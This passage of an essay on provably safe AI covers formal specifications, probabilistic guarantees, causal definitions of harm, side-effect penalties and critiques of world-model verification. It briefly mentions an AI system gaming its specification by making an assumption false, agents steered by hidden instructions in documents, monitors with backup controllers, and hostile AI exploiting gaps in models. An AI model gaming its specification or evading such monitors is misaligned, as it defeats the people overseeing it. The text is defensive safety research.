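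Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying some systems for a fixed period, after which they shut down or switch to a safe mode unless a verifier approves them again. This makes the proof easier because it has to cover a shorter time. But the fixed period limits only how long the system acts, and the effects of its actions may continue after it shuts down.

### The environment and its adversaries

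*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes security requirements, which apply when someone is attacking a system, from safety requirements, which limit harm from accidents and faults. One rule often has to serve as both. The paper's example is "refunds above $50 require approval", which an agent might break because of an attack or a mistake.

For the network rule, engineers might assume that an attacker can write anything the agent reads, including hidden instructions in a document, but cannot reprogram the switch. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar threat model, in which the attacker can influence the agent's instructions and data, and a monitor enforces the policy. But its method also has to assume that the attacker cannot invalidate the tools' failure probabilities, an assumption that a switch that blocks everything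 does not need. This assumption is strong because a filter that misses only one in 1,000 ordinary private messages might miss every message in some unusual format, and an attacker needs to find only one such format.

The robot rule needs assumptions about how people move. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way up to a maximum speed, which affects how early the robot must brake. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1.5 metres per second each second. It takes one second to stop and travels 0.75 metres. Someone approaching at 2 metres per second comes 2 metres closer in that time. With another 0.7 metres for the sensor delay, the robot has to start braking when anyone is within 3.45 metres. If the specification also covers people running at 5 metres per second, this distance rises to about 7 metres.

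Without an assumed limit on obstacle speed, no moving robot could be proved safe from collisions, because an infinitely fast obstacle could hit it. But an assumption can also be so favorable that an unsafe robot meets the specification. For example, a robot with no brakes would pass if the specification assumed that pedestrians always step aside.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts of the environment that react to the system from those that do not. The weather does not react to a robot, so engineers can describe it with probabilities taken from data. For people who may react, or even try to defeat the safety measures, the paper proposes assuming the worst behaviour that law and common knowledge make reasonable.

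### The tolerated probability

Small risks add up. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If an agent takes a million actions, each with at most a one in a million chance of breaking the rule, the sum is 1. Since every probability is at most 1, this bound is worthless. To keep the total risk to 1 in 10,000, the limit for each action has to be 1 in 10 billion:

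10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰

Testing alone could hardly show this, since the rule of three calls for 30 billion actions without a failure.

Adding the risks of individual actions overstates the chance of a failure if failures are independent, but it can be exact if they are not. For a million actions that each have a one in a million chance of failure, the risks add up to 100%. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 63%. If a flaw instead strikes exactly once, at a random point in the million actions, each action still has a one in a million chance of failure, but a failure is certain.

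Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate that it has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of holding for n steps. When ε is one in a million, that chance is 37% over a million steps. The calculation is valid if the risk at each step is at most ε regardless of what happened before. If ε is only each step's risk averaged over all possible histories, as with the flaw that strikes once, the only safe bound on the total risk is the sum of the risks at each step. When the total risk is as small as 1 in 10,000, the two methods give almost the same answer.

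A deterministic guarantee avoids the problem, because zero risk per action is still zero after a million actions. The network rule can have one, since engineers can prove that a switch forwards nothing from certain ports. But the proof establishes zero risk only in a formal model of the switch. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, point out that a perfectly implemented system can still suffer errors caused by its surroundings, such as a flipped bit in memory.

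He and colleagues argue that for complex machines in the physical world, developers should give up deterministic guarantees and aim for probabilistic ones. If f(x) is 1 when the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, the two targets are:

- Deterministic: f(x) = 0 for every possible scenario x.
- Probabilistic: the average of f(x), weighted by how often each scenario occurs, is less than a threshold θ.

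The paper's case rests mostly on feasibility. Proofs about every scenario either take too much computation or are too cautious to be of much use, and after decades of work nobody has shown that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads. Society also accepts thresholds elsewhere. The paper cites 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for self-driving cars, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. The units matter as much as the numbers, because at 10⁻⁴ per item, a warehouse robot that handles 10,000 items a day may fail about once a day.

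This is a convincing argument against waiting for perfect proofs, but an average can hide a high risk to a small group. A delivery robot that fails only when it meets a wheelchair could stay below the threshold θ and still be very dangerous to wheelchair users. A specification could set a separate threshold for each group, but someone would have to identify the groups first.

The probabilistic target is also hard to prove. He and colleagues start with the failure rate in simulation and add three errors, one for the limited sample, one for differences between the simulated and real machine, and one for differences between the simulated and real environment. The total must be below θ. Statisticians know how to bound the sampling error, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the simulated and real environment is hard to quantify. Until someone can bound that gap, the result is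 an estimate rather than a proof.

He and colleagues would combine the two kinds of guarantee. Developers would prove that the machine never fails within a set of scenarios simple enough to verify, and use statistics for the rest. For the delivery robot, the proof might cover braking on dry, level pavements, and the statistics might cover ice. (Who should choose θ or ε is a separate question.)

### What happens when an assumption fails

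Engineers often write assumptions and guarantees as a single formula:

assumptions → guarantees

The arrow means "if … then". In logic, such a statement is true whenever its first half is false. Once an assumption fails, any behaviour satisfies the specification, which *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation of such formulas. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane appears, the system could serve none of them and still meet its specification.

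A system can even satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. In another of their examples, a coach promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by injuring one of them. Similarly, if the delivery robot's specification assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot can frighten a pedestrian into running and then do anything without violating the specification.

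Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues want a system to meet its guarantees when its assumptions about its environment hold, and to do as well as it can when those assumptions fail. It should also keep trying when it cannot be certain of success, and help its environment satisfy the assumptions. Every method the researchers reviewed fell short on at least one of these goals.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) offers a partial remedy. It describes a tool that builds controllers for which a finite number of broken safety assumptions can cause only a finite number of broken safety guarantees. This is useful for a server that drops a request and then recovers, but much less useful for the robot rule, since the number of injuries could be finite and still large.

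For dangerous systems, it makes more sense to write a second, smaller specification that depends on fewer assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars. Monitors check whether the assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup controller takes over and keeps to a core set of rules. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as one system. Separate proofs about the two controllers might not cover the handover between them.

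For the network rule, the obvious fallback is that a switch forwards nothing if it loses its settings. The delivery robot has no fallback that works everywhere, because it can stop safely on a wide pavement but not on a tram line. Its specification could require it to enter only places it can leave using the backup controller alone.

### A usefulness condition

An unplugged agent sends no data, and a robot that never leaves its depot runs nobody over. If a specification contains only prohibitions, doing nothing is often the easiest way to satisfy it. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens") from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). For the robot, a liveness property might be:

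□ (order → ◇ delivered)

The diamond means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires every order to end in a delivery. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) sets out 30 properties in temporal logic for systems of AI agents, including both liveness and safety properties.

Requiring that a parcel arrive "eventually" is weak, because nobody can ever observe a violation. A parcel that has not arrived may still arrive later. A practical specification would set a deadline, such as two hours when the route is open.

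Mitsch and colleagues proved that their safe robots can still reach a goal and get through intersections. Such liveness proofs are useful because safety margins can make a robot very slow. With the braking and sensor delay assumed earlier, the delivery robot would have to slow to 0.3 metres per second to come within 0.9 metres of someone who might walk into its path. A liveness proof shows that the model contains a way to reach the goal under certain conditions, but not that the robot will get through a crowd on time.

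A usefulness condition for the agent might require it to answer every request from inside the network within a minute. A computer can check this easily. It is much harder to require correct answers, because the specification would have to define a correct answer to any question an employee might ask.

### From one rule to everything people want

A complete network rule might read: "No packet from the machines on this list ever leaves the network, whatever software they run and whatever the agent reads. If the switch loses its settings, it forwards nothing. The agent answers every internal request within a minute." Almost every term refers to something inside a computer. The exceptions are people who carry information out and physical leaks, such as radio signals from a cable.

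A complete safety rule for a robot has to use terms such as "person", "injury" and "what would have happened otherwise". A program can have a variable called "person", but whether its value is correct depends on who is actually in the robot's path.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if developers could make it work. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the delivery robot.

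| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company simply sends the robot out |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | People watch recordings of its trips |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A language model decides whether a plan would "injure no one" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | "Speed never exceeds 1.5 metres per second" |
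| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts | "Never hit a person", where a neural network recognises people |
| 5 | Rules that AI composes from parts, all of which people have audited | Audited rules for each type of street |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | "Injures no one", with every term defined |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Safety, privacy, courtesy and everything else people care about |

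The network rule is at level 3, which is enough. Engineers routinely write specifications like this for automatic controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other simple rules that would be valuable soon, such as requiring that DNA synthesisers provably cannot make certain pathogens and that AI chips work only in permitted places.

Specifying the robot rule at level 4 avoids having to write a formula for what a person looks like, but it makes the neural network that recognises people part of the trusted base. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a substitute for a concept such as harm may work well in normal situations and fail once a system starts optimising for it. A planner that searches thousands of routes for one that the network classifies as free of people may find one that the network has misclassified.

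A general-purpose chatbot is harder still to specify. To prove that it never gives harmful advice, developers would need a model of the world detailed enough to predict what happens when people follow the advice. They could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need to read its beliefs reliably, which is difficult for black-box models. Blocking its network connection would not help, because the advice is the output its users want.

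## Can harm be defined precisely enough to prove its absence?

In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots a First Law that forbids them to injure a person, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn this law into something a program could check. They were thinking mainly of "softbots", software agents that carry out commands on a computer. In one of their examples, a user tells a softbot to free up disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

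Instead of defining harm in general, Weld and Etzioni have the user list conditions that the agent must not disturb, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape". Wherever such a condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every step of the agent's plan, so the agent checks each action against the conditions before adding it. An agent told to free up space, for example, can copy a file to tape before deleting it or find the space another way. If neither is possible, it refuses the command. A weaker kind of rule, which a direct order overrides, requires the agent only to tidy up by the end, for instance by recompressing files it has unpacked.

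These rules are easy to check because they rest on strong assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, predicts its own effects exactly, and is the only thing that changes anything. In a shared office, the agent would be in breach if a colleague deleted a file. The second half of Asimov's law is harder still, because an agent that has to prevent harm by others might spend all its time looking for danger. The list also protects only what somebody thought to put on it. Covering everything else would require a general definition of harm.

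### Two drugs with the same death rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows with a medical example that counting bad outcomes is not enough to define harm. Suppose half the patients with some disease die without treatment. Drug A saves 60% of those who would have died and affects no one else. Drug B prevents every death from the disease, but it causes an allergic reaction that kills 20% of all patients at random.

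| Out of 100 patients | No drug | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Live, but would have died without the drug | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived without the drug | – | 0 | 10 |

Both drugs meet a specification that limits the death rate to 20%. But doctors prefer drug A, because drug B kills ten people who would have lived.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action:

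harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U(actual) is how good the actual outcome is for the patient, and U(default) is how good the outcome would have been for the same patient under the default action. The average covers everything we don't know about the patient, such as whether they have the allergy. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the harm is 0 for drug A and 0.1 for drug B. Benefit, which counts only gains, is 0.3 for drug A and 0.4 for drug B. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is why the death rates are the same.

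The definition can make a practical difference. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. They counted harm as having worse symptoms than with no drug, and did not include side effects. In the model, lowering the dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Proving a limit on this kind of harm takes more than trial results, because no patient can both take a drug and go without it. A trial of either drug would show that 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients die. Anywhere from none to all of that 20% might have lived without the drug, so the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and a verifier that has to allow for the worst case would assign 0.2 to both drugs. To tell the drugs apart, the verifier needs a causal model of how each one works, which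 becomes part of the trusted base.

### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. If u(o) is how good outcome o is for a person, an action harms that person when two conditions hold:

- u(o) < d: the actual outcome o is worse than the default level.
- u(o) < u(o′): taking this action rather than some alternative caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

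To test whether an action "caused" an outcome here, we imagine the alternative action, but we may also hold other facts as they actually were. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death under this test.

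*Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures the size of a harm as max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), where d is the default utility, u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome under an alternative. This is how far the person falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If there are several alternatives, the measure uses the one that gives the largest result.

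With a cure as the default, they find that drug B harms the 20% of patients it kills before the disease can. Drug A harms 16%, because 20 of every 100 patients die on it and 16 of those would have survived on drug B, if the two drugs' effects are independent. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call drug A less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues respond that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats no patients would not count as harming any of them.

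Both objections are fair. But a safety specification can handle the idle hospital with a separate usefulness condition, so the narrower definition by Richens and colleagues seems better suited to one. It is also easier to compute. Deciding whether an action caused harm in the sense of Beckers and colleagues can take time exponential in the number of variables, although they expect most models of harm to be small.

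### Two sufficient causes

Suppose two hospital machines each give a patient a lethal dose at the same moment. If only one machine had done nothing, the patient would still have died. On both definitions, neither machine harmed the patient. The definition by Beckers and colleagues does, however, count the two actions together as a cause of death, and each action as part of that cause.

This could undermine a real proof. If both machines read the same faulty record, they always make the same mistake at the same time, so each manufacturer could correctly prove that its own machine never harms anyone. The specification would have to treat the two machines as one system, or forbid each from being even part of a cause of harm.

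### Failure to help

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions can give this verdict if the default is that Robin has no clubs. Beckers and colleagues compare this with a customer who leaves no tip, which plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. The causal facts are the same in both places, so the difference must come from the default.

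Defining harm relative to a default level of well-being can fail to distinguish harming someone from not helping them. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him. Unknown to Alice, Eve would not have dared to rob a man holding a golf club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default level has to be higher than Bob's well-being after it. But then Alice also counts as having harmed Bob, because giving him the clubs would have led to a better outcome. With default actions, we can specify separately that Eve should not rob people and that Alice need not give presents.

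### When the baseline reverses the verdict

A patient can take a medicine that keeps them stable (worth 0.5) or have an operation with a 90% chance of curing them (worth 1) and a 10% chance of killing them (worth 0). Beckers and colleagues consider two defaults for a case like this. If the default is full health, the medicine falls short by 0.5 and the operation by 0.1 on average, so the operation is less harmful. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has lived with the medicine for years, the medicine does no harm and the operation's expected harm is 0.05, so the medicine is less harmful even though the treatments are the same.

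The result also depends on which actions the model lists as available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its way. It swerves into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob, but hitting the other car would have injured him more. Beckers and colleagues call harm "strict" if the alternative would not have been even worse. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob says he could have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the list makes the harm strict. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a finding of strict harm by leaving an option out of the model.

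Comparing treatments in pairs, without a fixed default, causes a different problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a third of patients do best on drug X, then Y, then Z. Another third do best on Y, then Z, then X, and the rest on Z, then X, then Y. Two thirds of patients do worse on Y than on X, two thirds do worse on Z than on Y, and two thirds do worse on X than on Z. Whichever drug a doctor chooses, another would harm fewer patients by comparison.

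Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. But if only survival matters, expected utility cannot distinguish drug A from drug B. Comparing every drug with the same default also prevents a circular ranking, but the ranking then depends on that default.

### Headaches against a death

A specification for a whole population also has to add up harms to different people. If a headache counts as one millionth of a death, then five million headaches outweigh one death. Many people reject the idea that enough headaches can outweigh a death, however little each headache counts. Their judgments may also depend on the source of a risk. They may consider exposing five million people to a one in a million risk of death worse than one certain death if the risk comes from poison gas, but not if it comes from driving to a pharmacy.

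Beckers and colleagues attribute such reactions to people overweighting some small probabilities and ignoring others. In one of their examples, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves this, but most people prefer the faster car. A formula that treats a risk of one in two million as zero reproduces their preference.

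Such weights may describe people well, but they are a poor basis for a safety specification. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would have about 500 more fatal accidents. Beckers and colleagues make a more useful suggestion, which is to list in advance the groups that a policy must not single out and add a penalty if the average harm to any of them exceeds the general average by more than a set amount. Someone still has to choose the penalty and decide how much harm a headache counts as.

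### Who lives and dies later

Almost any action changes who later lives or dies. A delivery robot makes a pedestrian wait, the pedestrian makes a driver wait, and after some months traffic all over the city is slightly different. If 100 people a year die on the roads, about 100 still will, but they may be mostly different people. Compared with leaving the robot in its depot, using it then harms nearly 100 people a year and benefits about as many others. A bus or a cyclist has the same effect, so by this comparison nobody could prove any of them harmless.

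The definition is open to this objection because it depends on what happens to each person, the same feature that separated the two drugs. A limit on the total death rate would not have this problem.

One reply is to limit the time horizon. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm one time step at a time, by comparing a person's outcomes at that step under two actions. This excludes distant effects, but it also misses delayed harms, such as those of a slow poison.

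Another reply is to count only the effects that follow chosen causal paths, as Richens and colleagues do in their definition of path-specific harm. For the delivery robot, we could exclude every path that passes through other people's later choices. But that rule would also exclude the harm done by a chatbot's bad advice, which always passes through somebody's choice. The causal model also doesn't always show which paths to count. If Alice steals $1 from Bob and this stops Eve from stealing $2 from him, most people would say that Alice harmed Bob. If Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, many would say that she did not harm him overall. Richens and colleagues describe both stories with the same equations, so they have to include the effect on Eve in one and exclude it in the other. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result.

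A specification could also limit a system's responsibility to harm that follows from breaking a duty, such as the duty to give way. Mitsch and colleagues did this when they made obstacles responsible for hitting a robot from behind. This approach requires an agreed list of duties. Such a list exists for traffic, where it could be the basis of formal rules for driving, but not for most of what an AI system might do.

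It may be better to judge harm by what the system could have predicted. Nobody can foresee which pedestrian will die next month because a robot crossed the road today, so each person's predicted risk hardly changes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes this approach. Designers name a harmful event, and the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of that event by more than a set factor, compared with not answering. Foreseeable harm through other people's choices still counts. But the two drugs again become indistinguishable, at least when nobody can tell in advance who has the allergy, because every patient then has a 20% predicted risk of death on either drug.

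### Limiting side effects instead

Before these causal definitions, some AI researchers tried to avoid defining harm by limiting how much a system changes its surroundings. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It measures how many states of the world the system has put out of reach, compared with a baseline:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(s from baseline) − R(s from now))

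In the simplest version, R is 1 if the system can still reach state s, and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a robot can be in any of four cells of a room that contains a vase. The vase is either intact or broken, so there are eight possible states. Moving to another cell incurs no penalty, because the robot can move back. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the four states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5.

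In 2019, Alexander Turner and two co-authors proposed attainable utility preservation. They give the system a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the system could achieve goal i from then on. The absolute-value bars mean that gains are penalized as much as losses, which discourages the system from acquiring power as well as from breaking things. The extra goals can even be random. Turner and other colleagues later made the method work in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on a simulation of growing and dying cells.

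The choice of baseline matters here too. If the baseline is the starting state, a restaurant robot may try to stop customers from eating, since nobody can restore eaten food. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back afterwards. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoids both problems.

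In a small model, a verifier could prove a limit on either penalty. But neither penalty distinguishes harm from other changes. Permanently curing a disease also makes some states unreachable, while severe pain that passes may leave every state reachable. Krakovna and colleagues later recast the idea as preserving the system's ability to carry out future tasks. The 2022 definitions again required a judgment of how good each outcome is for people, which both penalties were designed to avoid.

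### Manipulation and loss of autonomy

Some harms lie in how a decision came about, so no condition on the final state can detect them. Suppose two people each decide to sell their house after talking to a chatbot. One chatbot gave accurate information, and the other played on its user's fear of being alone. Both users may end up with the same beliefs, money and satisfaction, even though the second was wronged.

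Causal definitions of harm can account for how an outcome came about, but they also require a measure of how good each outcome is for the person, and manipulation can change what that person wants. If a chatbot turns someone into a keen gambler, the result may be a harm by their old preferences and a benefit by their new ones. The definitions do not determine which preferences to use.

A definition that measures harm against a default outcome can miss loss of autonomy. An AI assistant might take over someone's finances, friendships and diet, and choose better than they would have. If the definition counts only money, companionship and health, that person has not been harmed, whichever default is used. The definition could also count whether people make their own decisions, but someone who approves every suggestion without reading it would pass most simple tests of that.

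*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of a decision relative to the AI's internal model of the world. A rule based on this definition could cover some manipulation if developers could read the AI's model reliably.

### Permitted actions instead of prohibited outcomes

Developers can often avoid defining harm by specifying what a system may do. For a machine that dispenses medicine, the specification might be "give only drugs on this list, within the dose range for the patient's weight, and only after a pharmacist has approved the prescription". A verifier can prove that the machine's software follows this specification without a model of the human body.

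Doctors and regulators still have to think about harm when they write the list of permitted actions. They would probably include drug A and leave out drug B, for the reason that Richens and colleagues formalised. But they can use trials, biology and judgment without having to turn their reasoning into a formula. A system restricted to this list stops when something unforeseen comes up, whereas a system given only a list of prohibited outcomes would go ahead.

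A proof that a system takes only actions on a permitted list guarantees less than a proof that it causes no harm. A permitted drug can still kill a patient with an unknown allergy, and two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so the list has to cover combinations as well as single actions. The list also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include, such as a dose outside the normal range that an emergency doctor may need to give.

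This approach suits actions that come in a few well-understood kinds, such as doses, payments and network packets. It works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list every sentence it may write. Developers could restrict the chatbot to prepared answers, but that would remove most of its value.

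## Can the physical world be modelled well enough for a proof to hold?

Engineers don't need to model the human body to prove that a machine dispenses only approved drugs. Many other safety claims depend on what happens outside the computer, such as whether a robot stops in time or a power grid stays within its limits. Proving these claims requires a model of the physical world, and no such model is perfectly accurate.

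### How model error adds to the risk

Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of a disaster is at most ε. Suppose also that for every event, the real probability differs from the model's by at most δ. The disaster is one of these events, so its real probability is at most

ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the guarantee is 0.001000001, or about one in a thousand. A better proof would hardly help, because the guarantee would still be one in a thousand even if ε were zero. The real risk may be much lower, but the proof doesn't show that.

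δ is also hard to measure. If engineers could check their model only by waiting for disasters, they would still need the billions of trips that the rule of three requires, even with a proof. Checking parts of the model separately helps when they can do it. For example, they can test a robot's brakes thousands of times in a laboratory and then use mechanics to calculate stopping distances in conditions they have never tested.

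Small errors in a model add up over many steps, just as small risks do, but some errors do less damage. If the real probability of any event is at most ten times the model's, the real risk is at most 10ε, or one in 100 million in this example. But ten times zero is zero, so this bound holds only if the model gives some probability to everything that can happen, and the model of the wet floor gave none to a sideways slide.

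### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of provable safety focused on such gaps between models and the world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers it point by point.

Dickson argued that proofs work on systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society from which a proof could start. He pointed to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified beforehand that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. He concluded that people might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods.

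Ammann concedes Dickson's point that every guarantee is about a model. They disagree about how much such a guarantee is worth.

Dalrymple and colleagues think our best physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. A model could therefore start from physics and build up through atoms, molecules and fluids. But knowing the laws doesn't mean we can calculate with them. Nobody can work out from particle physics how a crowd will move, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say this approach would take an immense amount of computation.

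In practice, engineers use simpler models fitted to measurements. Ammann gives the example of a table tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. The robot won some matches against people, but Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound. The robot's wins show that a rough model can be good enough for playing table tennis, but not that it is good enough for a proof.

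Dickson also objected that a proof about the physical world would need impossibly detailed data about the world's starting state. This is a serious problem if the model has to predict exactly what will happen, but much less serious if it only has to set limits on what could happen. To prove that the delivery robot can stop in time, engineers need to know how fast pedestrians can move, but they don't need to know where each one is going.

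This reply fails when small differences grow quickly. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, and any limits the model can set soon become too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts this and says that guaranteed safe AI is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate. Dickson's objection therefore restricts the domains where guaranteed safety is a realistic goal, but does not rule it out altogether.

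He was less fair in saying that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply that a specification can set a permitted probability of harm. However, a non-zero target doesn't make the model more accurate, so δ still has to be small.

### Models that allow too much

Ammann's main answer to model error is to use what computer scientists call a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything that can really happen and usually much that cannot. For example, a model in which a temperature can take any value below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. If the specification holds in every case the model includes, it also holds in reality.

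The same idea works with probabilities if engineers use a set of models, as in the wet floor example. If one of the models describes the world accurately, a limit of ε on the risk that holds under every model also holds in reality, with no δ to add. People can't be certain that the set contains an accurate model, but if they think there is a probability η that it doesn't, the total risk is at most ε + η.

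This is still an improvement when limits are easier to know than exact values. An engineer who cannot predict how slippery a pavement will be tomorrow may be very confident that its friction will lie within a certain range. But η is a judgment, and no proof can show that nothing important was left out.

Allowing for more possibilities also makes the specification harder to meet. On the four-cell floor, suppose we allow for the wet robot sliding right as well as down. Whatever the controller commands, two slides can now take the robot from cell 1 to the stairs. No controller meets the specification, so the robot has to stay switched off.

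Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer and another critic of these plans, doubts that engineers can avoid this outcome. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible and still allow useful conclusions. That is too sweeping for machines, since Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robots could reach a goal even when obstacles could move in any way up to a maximum speed. His objection is much stronger where nobody knows such limits.

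Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring a system while it runs an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. Ammann has the better argument here, because the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail.

A very capable AI system might also exploit whatever the model leaves out. Ammann restricts her claims to systems that are not capable enough to discover and use new physical principles. For more capable systems, the set of models could be missing something no scientist knows about.

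### Proving that DNA is harmless

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing tool Hypothesis, says he likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time listing the threats that worry them and working out directly whether each one is a real problem.

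His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for machines that synthesise DNA. As he describes it, such a machine would have to prove that each piece of DNA it makes is safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". According to him, about 40% of the RNA (a molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, among other things) in humans is unknown, and scientists recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles but have little idea what it does.

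Dickson similarly argued that nobody could predict how dangerous a new virus is without simulating a whole human body in molecular detail. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that judges which DNA is safe. They assume that a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences. The designers then have to prove only that the machine cannot make any other sequence, even if a hostile AI system controls the computer that sends it orders.

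This reply works because it replaces a question about biology with a comparison of two strings of letters. The board still has to judge the biology when it decides what belongs on the list, and it makes those decisions without a proof. A researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for approval. Someone might also order several permitted pieces and join them, so the board would have to consider combinations too.

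Ammann's reply is more ambitious. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect a human, she argues, we don't need to simulate a body:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes encode.
2. List every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
3. For each pair, model how the two interact within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.
4. If no pair can help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone.

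The test deliberately overstates the danger, so it would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. To allow some of these therapies, Ammann suggests building a library of antibodies, each able to neutralise one of the dangerous proteins, and refusing to synthesise a sequence only if no antibody works against its protein.

She admits that this is beyond current capabilities. Each step would need a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous one. The conclusion also would not establish that the DNA is harmless, because a sequence could encode a toxin that harms people without any virus entering a cell, or a virus that destroys crops.

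Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that nobody can prove an arbitrary piece of DNA harmless, and the replies give no reason to think anyone will soon. But a machine that makes only DNA sequences on a predefined list is a realistic goal, and it could prevent much of the same harm.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would cover only its design. Dickson asked how anyone could know that a particular machine matches that design and has no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Unlike checking a proof, which a mathematician can do at home, checking a machine may mean taking it apart.

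Ammann proposes using cryptography to link each proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the design or the proof, but not that the factory followed the design. Ammann agrees that the hardware would also have to be trustworthy.

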